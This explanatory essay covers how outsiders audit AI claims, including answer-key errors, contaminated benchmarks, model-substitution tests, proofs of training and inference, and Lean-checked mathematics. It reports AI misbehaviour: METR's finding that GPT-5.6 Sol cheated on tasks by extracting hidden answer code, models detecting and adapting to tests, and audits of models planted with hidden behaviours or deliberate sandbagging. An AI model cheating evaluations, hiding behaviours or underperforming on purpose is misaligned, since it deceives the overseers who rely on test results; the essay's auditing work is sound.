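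A test can be severe for one claim but not for another. Suppose a vendor advertises that its system detects fabricated citations, and the system passes the 59-citation test. If 2% of citations are fabricated, a program that always prints "genuine" would pass the same test 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30), because it passes whenever the sample contains no fabrications. Passing is fairly good evidence that the system's overall accuracy is above 95%, but the program that always prints "genuine" is 98% accurate and detects nothing. A severe test of the vendor's claim would need to include many fabricated citations.

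Mayo's account builds on Karl Popper's but, according to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024), makes severity depend on the whole procedure behind a result, including choices that researchers never report. Suppose a vendor tests a system that is right 95% of the time on 20 separate samples of 59 citations and publishes one with no errors. The published sample looks like a severe test, but the vendor had a 63% chance of getting at least one error-free sample (1 − 0.9515²⁰). Registering the plan in advance would expose the other 19 samples. The same paper argues that registration doesn't make severity easier to evaluate when researchers are allowed to deviate from their plans, so a registered plan is little protection if the vendor can revise it midway.

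There is an old dispute about whether the rule for stopping a test affects what the data show. It is among those covered in Mayo's 2018 book, and fifteen researchers were invited to respond to the book in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). On a common Bayesian view, one error in 93 trials is the same evidence whether the auditor planned 93 trials from the start or extended a test of 59. Mayo's rule, which takes the auditor's plan into account, is safer for an audit, because a vendor who may stop at any time can keep testing until the results look good.

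Bayesians have a better objection, which is that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was to begin with. Suppose that one citation checker in twenty is 99% accurate and the rest are exactly 95% accurate. A 99% system passes the 59-trial test 55% of the time, and a 95% system passes 4.8% of the time. Among the products that pass, the share that are 99% accurate is

(0.05 × 0.553) / (0.05 × 0.553 + 0.95 × 0.0485) ≈ 0.37

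A product can pass a test at 95% confidence and still probably be no better than 95% accurate. The confidence level means that a system that bad would pass at most 5% of the time, and it isn't the probability that this system is good. Nobody knows what share of products are good, so it makes sense for an auditor to report how severe the test was and for buyers to combine that with their own estimate of the share.

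### Wrong answer keys

An auditor can only count errors against an answer key, and the key may contain errors too. If 3% of its entries were wrong, at random, a system that was right 95% of the time would appear right 92.3% of the time. If the key came from the same incomplete database as the system's verdicts, the system would seem more accurate than it is, because both would contain the same mistakes.

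Widely used tests of AI models have had worse keys than that. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source Python software, and its score depends on whether each fix passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4%:

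- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In one case the description covered a single bug and the tests checked the fixes for three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

That is about 82 of the 500 problems. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a good model kept failing.

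FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had a similar defect. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organization Epoch AI, posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the June 12 version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in AI mathematical ability.

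So expert vetting doesn't guarantee a correct answer key, even for questions with definite answers. The easiest way to find the key's mistakes is to recheck the cases where a strong system disagrees with it, but this biases the result. Suppose the auditor rechecks the system's 24 supposed errors and finds that the key was wrong about six. Accuracy rises to 382 / 400, or 95.5%. But she hasn't rechecked the 376 verdicts that matched the key, and any that are wrong still count as successes. She should recheck a random sample of those verdicts too.

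### Questions the model has seen

A model may also do well because its training data contained the test. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public repositories, which many AI developers use for training. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One hidden test required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which release had introduced that parameter.

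OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away during its 15 turns of questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

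OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that test too. A rise that fast could come from better models, exposure to the tasks or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

A citation checker can legitimately rely on some memory. If the system recognizes a famous ruling because it appeared thousands of times in the training data, the lawyer still gets a correct verdict. The test score is misleading only if the test contains a larger share of familiar rulings than her work does, or if the developer trained the system on the test's own labels. An auditor can guard against both by including rulings issued after the training ended and fabricated citations that nobody has published.

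Evaluators quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also worry that models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

### Scoring rules

With a sound key and unseen questions, a score still depends on what the tester counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

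| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes measures how well it finds loopholes. Excluding cheats left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied mainly on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

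The same choice could arise in the citation audit. Suppose the auditor discovers that in 30 of the 400 trials the system found her answer key in a shared folder and copied from it. Of its 376 correct verdicts, 346 were its own work. Its accuracy is 94% if she counts the copied answers as correct, 93.5% if she drops those trials and 86.5% if she counts them as errors. A lawyer will have no answer key for the system to copy, so 94% is the wrong figure for a lawyer to use. The best remedy is to rerun the 30 trials with the folder locked.

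### The Epic sepsis model

A well-documented gap between a developer's figures and outside ones comes from medicine. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. Wu and Zhang reported the same measure for their face classifier, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

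In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 (67%) of them. It gave alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which only about 12% involved sepsis.

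Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* puts Epic's sample at 405,000 patient encounters, enough to make sampling error negligible. Epic's results differed from the researchers' because the two measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. A model can score well on Epic's definition by using signs that a doctor has already ordered treatment, when a warning is no longer much use.

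Later evidence on this version agrees with the 2021 result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

Epic released a much better second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92; Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. This time the outside test broadly confirmed the developer's claim, so it would be unfair to cite the 2021 study as evidence about the current product.

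The new version still gives many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. The score needed to catch that 60% also varied, from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's alert setting could get very different results. The researchers also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no usable score in the first hour without a blood count.

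Three other studies measured how much a scoring choice can change the result when the model and the patients stay the same. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports on 77,000 patients scored by the first version and varies which predictions count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applies the second version to 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine and compares one score per stay with hourly scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares results under three official definitions of sepsis for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham.

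| Model and patients | Scoring choice | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| | Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| | Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Version 2, Tufts | One score per stay | 0.86 |
| | Scores taken hour by hour | 0.62 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | Medicare's definition | 0.94 |
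| | The definition most common in research | 0.89 |
| | The definition for public health surveillance | 0.85 |

The Tufts result shows how a standard scoring method can make a model look better than it is. Scoring by stay uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, compared with almost a week for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The model gave six false alerts for every true one when scored by stay, and 24 when scored hour by hour. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that hourly scoring also depends on debatable choices, such as how far ahead a warning should count.

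Sampling error was tiny in all of these studies. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.89, with an interval of 0.89 to 0.90 after adjusting for patients who came in more than once. A hospital that read this interval as the range of results to expect would be badly misled, because changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by several times the interval's width. The mix of patients mattered more. The same model's AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and those patients were probably easy to tell apart from the very sick.

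### Rare failures and untested conditions

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary sample to catch. The citation system lets through ten fabrications in every 10,000 citations, and these are the errors that could get a lawyer suspended. A random sample of 400 verdicts has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The auditor can measure this failure with less work by planting fabrications. If she gave the system 200 invented citations, it would miss about ten, enough for a rough estimate of how often it misses them. The estimate would apply to real briefs only if her inventions were about as convincing as the ones chatbots produce.

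An auditor can't plant test cases for failures that nobody knows how to provoke. To show with 95% confidence that a disastrous error occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 verdicts, she would need 29,956 trials without one, which would take about 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Most claims that a system almost never fails in some serious way therefore can't rest on sampling alone. They also need support from knowledge of how the system works or from safeguards that limit the damage.

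A sample also provides no direct evidence about conditions it left out. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have shown that the rocket's guidance software would fail on Ariane 5. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much outside the settings of the test. For the citation system, the tests might leave out a database outage, a court that changes how it numbers cases, or an opponent who designs fake citations to get past this checker. The opponent is the hardest to allow for because he can look for the system's errors and use only those, so its error rate on a random sample doesn't predict how often he will succeed.

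The auditor can create some of these conditions on purpose, but each needs its own trials. An error-free run of 59 in each of ten conditions would take 590 lookups and cover only the conditions she had thought of.

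## How can an outsider check that the claimed process was used?

An auditor's test results apply to the lawyer's ruling only if the tested process produced it. A vendor could pass the audit with one model and serve customers a cheaper one, train the system on the auditor's test citations, or skip the database search to save money. An outsider can't rule these out by asking the vendor, or by asking the system, since systems' reports about themselves are often wrong.

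Most of the available methods start with a commitment, in which the vendor fixes its account of the process before it knows which part the auditor will check. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, so a vendor that publishes the hash of its model's weights can't later present different weights as the originals. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights themselves.

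### Re-running part of the training

Suppose the vendor claims to have trained the system on a particular set of labeled citations that didn't include the auditor's. Nobody can simply read the training data off the finished weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) uses the term "proof-of-training-data" for the task of proving such a claim. The developer has to convince a verifier that training on a given dataset produced the weights, and the check must take much less compute than the training did.

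That requirement rules out repeating the whole training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes repeating only parts of it, an idea from proof-of-learning, a scheme in which a developer shows that he owns a model by producing training records that only its trainer would have. A typical check works like this:

1. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at regular intervals. These divide the run into segments.
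2. He hashes the checkpoints and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. This yields one short string, the root, which commits him to all of them, and he publishes it.
3. The auditor picks some segments at random.
4. The developer hands over those segments, with the few extra hashes that show they belong to the published root.
5. The auditor loads each starting checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares her weights with the committed ones at the end of the segment.

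The auditor must choose which segments to check only after the developer has committed, or the developer could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore takes its random numbers from something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The developer commits after every epoch (a pass through the training data) and can then delete the checkpoints that weren't selected. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits once, after training, and so must store the endpoints of every segment until then.

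The auditor can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers and parallel processors may add them in a different order each time. *SciCheck* measures how far her result is from the committed one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the developer ran the segment as claimed, the results differ only by rounding. The gap is larger if the developer tampered with the updates, used other data or never ran the segment.

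Repeating randomly chosen segments of a training run is a good way to show that the run took place, but a poor way to show that a small forbidden dataset played no part in it. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 59 of them, for about 6% of the cost of the training. If the vendor made up 50 segments, she has a 96% chance of drawing at least one. But if he trained on her test citations in a single segment and recorded other data for it, her chance of drawing that segment is only 5.9%. She would have to repeat 950 segments to raise it to 95%.

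The auditor could instead pick the segments in which the weights changed most. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) mentions this rule of thumb, but adds that no method then available had a formal security guarantee. It also describes how a developer could evade the whole scheme by training on other data first and recording only afterwards. She can rule this out by testing whether the first checkpoint looks like the random numbers from which training normally starts. That won't help if the citation vendor built his system on somebody else's model, because his first checkpoint will be a trained model even if he is honest. The auditor also has to see the weights, which many developers would refuse to show her.

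Protecting a training record from later changes doesn't show that the vendor entered true data in the first place. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the documents used in each step and commits to the resulting weights, so nobody can alter the entries later without detection. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't verify the computation. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also records every step, but lets verifiers challenge some of them. It needs compact commitments because a naive record of every step would be too long to produce and check.

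Zero-knowledge proofs could make sampling unnecessary. These cryptographic proofs let anyone check that a computation produced the stated result without seeing secret inputs such as the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and limits the computation needed by training only a small set of added weights. In its less demanding setting, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, though a laptop could check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds.

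*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a challenge of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Training a large model involves billions of tokens, so proving a whole run would take far longer. Even a complete proof wouldn't show that the labels in the training data were right, or that customers are using the model the vendor trained.

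### Comparing outputs with a reference model

An auditor who can only send citations to the vendor's system and read its rulings can compare those rulings with the output of a copy she knows is genuine. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets this up as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the provider runs the advertised model, so the service's outputs follow that model's probability distribution. The alternative is that the provider sends some prompts to another model, such as one with 8 billion parameters when the customer is paying for one with 70 billion.

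In the test proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor gets one response to each prompt from the service and many from her own copy of the advertised model, scores them all the same way, and notes where the service's response ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread. Bunching suggests a different model. In one trial, the rank test was better than the methods it was compared with at detecting a compressed version of the advertised model, with each weight stored in four bits.

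A vendor can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider who sends a small random fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If the citation vendor did this 5% of the time, about 20 of the auditor's 400 rulings would come from the cheaper model, and many of those would probably be right anyway.

A test can also wrongly accuse honest vendors. Two companies can run the same weights with different software or numerical precision and get slightly different text. A test that compares a service with a single reference copy may flag these differences as fraud. *API-TAIL* requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation, which is still high if cheating is rare. If 5 vendors in 100 substituted models, and the test caught 4 of them but also flagged 10% of the honest vendors, only about 30% of the flagged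 vendors would be cheating.

Besides the reference copy, the auditor needs only enough queries for a statistical test and a machine to run it on. She can download the copy if the model is open-weight, but the citation vendor's own version may exist only on his servers. Her requests should look like ordinary customers' requests, because a vendor who recognized them could send them all to the advertised model. A passing result applies to the service as a whole during the test, so it can't show which model made a particular ruling.

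### Tying one ruling to one model

Attestation can connect a particular ruling to a particular program. The vendor commits to the hash of the audited program and weights. When a processor that supports attestation loads a program, it computes the hash itself and signs it with a key built into the chip. The auditor, or the lawyer's own software, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the signed hash with the committed one. To substitute a cheaper model undetected, the vendor would have to forge the signature, extract the key, or find a flaw in the chip's protections.

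Because the program runs only once, attestation should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protections on such chips before. Vendors often have physical control of the machines, which gives them more ways to attack the hardware than a remote hacker has. A hash identifies a program without showing what it does, so someone must have examined the program itself. If the program consults an outside database, attesting the program doesn't show what the database contained.

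With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, an outsider doesn't have to trust the chip. The vendor commits to the weights and attaches to each ruling a proof that those weights produced that output from that input. To pass off a false claim, the vendor would have to break the cryptography or exploit a bug in the proving software.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed a proving system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 33.6 seconds for an input of 1,024 tokens, 341 times as long as running the model normally. For 2,048 tokens it took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as a normal run. These figures leave out one-off setup time and come from only one or two runs each.

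Other reported times are much longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used a different prover and no graphics processor, reports 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens on GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. The hardware and the steps counted differ, so these figures don't establish a trend.

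Longer outputs take longer to prove, because a model normally runs once for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate, based on earlier zkLLM timings for a 13-billion-parameter model, that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to generate the commitments.

The citation system is easier to check because each ruling is a single word. If each ruling took one pass over 1,024 tokens, then at the faster rate a 7-billion-parameter model could make 10,000 rulings in about 16 minutes, and proving them all would take almost four days. The auditor could reduce the proving time to under four hours by having the vendor commit to all 10,000 rulings and then demanding proofs for 400 that she picks at random.

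Proofs can take less computation if the auditor accepts weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to the model's internal values during the run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few of them for checking. The security depends on the assumption that a different computation would leave distinguishable values. Experiments in the paper support this assumption. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also includes some of the model's weights, so the method is less suitable for a vendor who wants to keep them secret.

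*NanoZK* (2026) keeps the zero-knowledge approach but makes a separate proof for each layer of the network. Many machines can work on the proofs at once, which shortens the wait, though every proof still has to be computed. A verifier can check the full set for a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds.

### Did the system search the database?

A proof that the right model ran may not show whether it consulted the database. The natural evidence for that is a log that neither the model nor the vendor can write to, such as one kept by the database's operator. Before the audit, the vendor would agree to record the time and citation of every ruling, and the auditor would match these records against the queries in the log.

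In the earlier example, the system searched for all 9,000 federal citations, answered the 1,000 state ones from memory, and claimed to have searched 9,300 times. The log would contain 9,000 queries, and matching the claims against it would identify each of the 300 false ones. Software can do the matching, so the check takes little effort. To get a false claim past it, the vendor would need the log keeper's help, or would have to send a query for every citation and ignore the results. With the second method, the log would contain 10,000 queries, but the database would have no effect on the rulings.

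To find out whether the search affects the system's output, the auditor has to interfere with it. She can leave the search running and change what it finds. This is a better test of the system's ordinary behaviour than switching the database off, as in the test of whether the system still claims to have searched, because the system might respond to an outage with an emergency procedure that it never uses otherwise.

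Suppose an auditor takes 400 genuine citations that the system has labeled "genuine", deletes a random 200 of them from a copy of the database it searches, and runs all 400 again using that copy. If the system labels 150 of the deleted citations "fabricated", compared with 4 of the untouched ones, the search result decided the label in about 73% of cases ((150 − 4) / 200). The auditor needs the untouched citations for comparison because some labels would change on a second run anyway.

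An unchanged ruling doesn't prove that the system ignored the search. It may have found nothing and then recognized a famous case from memory, which could be sensible. If rulings do change, the system is using the database, but possibly badly. The experiment also needs the cooperation of the vendor, who could make the system behave differently on the altered copy unless the auditor controls how it connects to the database.

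### Faults that nobody disclosed

All these methods test the vendor's claims, so they won't reveal a fault the vendor hasn't mentioned or doesn't know about. To find one, an auditor has to investigate the model without knowing what to look for. Researchers measure how well this works by planting faults for auditors to find.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, secret loyalty to a country or making up citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing the behaviour, a method inspired by 2025 work by Marks and colleagues. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models.

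The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used a helper model to write varied text fragments, and the agent read how the target model continued them outside the usual chat format.

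Tools for inspecting or altering the model's internal activations did worse than the best prompting tools. One meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence but the agent didn't use it, couldn't separate it from noise, or couldn't interpret it. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better with the same tools.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained with documents. On models trained with conversations it gave only modest gains, and those gains largely disappeared after the tougher of the two kinds of training against confession. An auditor won't know which of these models a commercial model resembles. Different methods also found different faults. Using chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64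 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program called Petri, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor should therefore use several methods.

An audit that finds nothing is only moderate evidence that there is no hidden fault. If the auditor initially thinks a fault is 50% likely and uses a method that detects such faults 58% of the time with no false alarms, a clean result lowers that probability only to about 30%.

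The assumption about false alarms is generous, because all 56 models in the benchmark had something to find and the experiment therefore can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses rules that account for false alarms. A red team of three or four people prepares models, some of which deliberately underperform on tests, and a blue team of the same size has to identify those models. To win outright, the blue team must be at least 90% confident that each deliberately underperforming model is doing so, and no more than 50% confident that any other model is. It must also support each positive identification with evidence that a referee rates as clear enough.

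### When to check the output instead

Checking the output is usually better than checking the process when it takes much less work and gives a result that is hard to dispute. For example, a lawyer with one citation to file can look the case up in ten minutes, and then it hardly matters which model ran or whether it searched.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the reader doesn't need to know how reliable the author is. A model whose proofs were wrong 90% of the time would still be a good source of theorems if people believed only the ones Lean had accepted.

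The reader has to trust Lean's kernel. She also has to check that the proof adds no unproven assumptions and doesn't use the keyword `sorry`, which lets an author leave out a step. And she has to check that the theorem stated in Lean means the same as the one she cares about, because Lean verifies only the theorem as stated.

OpenAI has released mathematics with and without this kind of check. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) came with a formal proof of each result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

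OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them.

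Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has carefully checked most of the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. Other reviewers have had trouble reading the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

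The good record of the formalized results doesn't show that the others are correct, and may even be a reason to trust them less. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs are wrong and Lean accepts 420 of the correct ones. All 100 errors are then among the remaining 580, so 17% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of the whole collection. The real difference depends on why a result has no Lean version, since some proofs may be correct but too laborious to translate.

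A Lean proof can also fail to match the paper it comes with. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorization and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

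Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result. Another estimate differs between the paper and the Lean code in both its statement and its proof. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

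According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI responds that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, but one who wants to use the four-derivative estimate has to check it herself. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical texts is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a translator that always works, but people can still compare one theorem with its Lean version.

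This comparison can itself be controversial. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists mathematically. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official prize problem statement doesn't accept unless the proof also establishes further properties. Running Lean again can't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the theorem means. According to a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists' own assessments of the code were mainly checks that it agrees with the written claims.

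Formal proofs also don't test claims about how the model worked. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant. Without the failures, outsiders can't work out how often the model presents a wrong proof as correct.

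Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, have accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking a proof in Lean can't help settle this dispute, because the proof is equally valid whether the model found it alone, needed a thousand attempts or took the main idea from someone else. Only records of the run could show which of these happened.

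## What does an audit of one process claim look like, step by step?

Suppose the citation system prints this sentence beside a ruling: "This verdict is trustworthy because I check every citation against a database and am right 95% of the time." The sentence contains three claims that need different evidence:

- The search claim is that the system queries the database for every citation.
- The accuracy claim is that its verdicts are right 95% of the time.
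- The range claim is that this verdict is of a kind the 95% covers.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. The word "because" adds the claim that the search makes the system accurate. An auditor can test this by switching the database off.

"Trustworthy" is also too broad, because a lawyer can cite a real ruling for something it never held. Searching for the ruling's name won't reveal that. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) points out that current checkers may catch fabricated cases but miss misrepresented ones. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors, and misrepresented content was the hardest kind for every system to detect. The auditor here tests only whether the cited ruling exists, so her finding has to state that limit.

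### Before the test

The auditor first records the process type she is testing, including the hash of the weights. The range is citations to federal appellate and state trial-court rulings, nine to one, in briefs filed in October 2026. She will report results separately for each court and label. She also sets the pass marks:

| What she tests | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The system searches for every citation | The database operator's log | A query for at least 99.9% of citations |
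| Its verdicts are right 95% of the time | Verdicts compared with court records | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 93% |
| It detects fabrications | 200 planted fakes for each kind of court | Lower end at least 90% for each |
| The search makes it accurate | A second test with the database off | Accuracy falls by at least 10 points |
| This verdict is covered | Its software version, date, court and label | All within the tested range, and lower end at least 95% for that court and label |

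The accuracy mark is 93% because a system that is right exactly 95% of the time would rarely produce an interval wholly above 95%. A program that always printed "genuine" could pass the accuracy test, but the planted fakes would expose it.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust in AI systems as sources of knowledge should rest partly on demonstrated competence and falsifiability. Fixing the pass marks in advance makes the vendor's claim falsifiable, because everyone then knows which results would count against it.

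### The sample and the answer key

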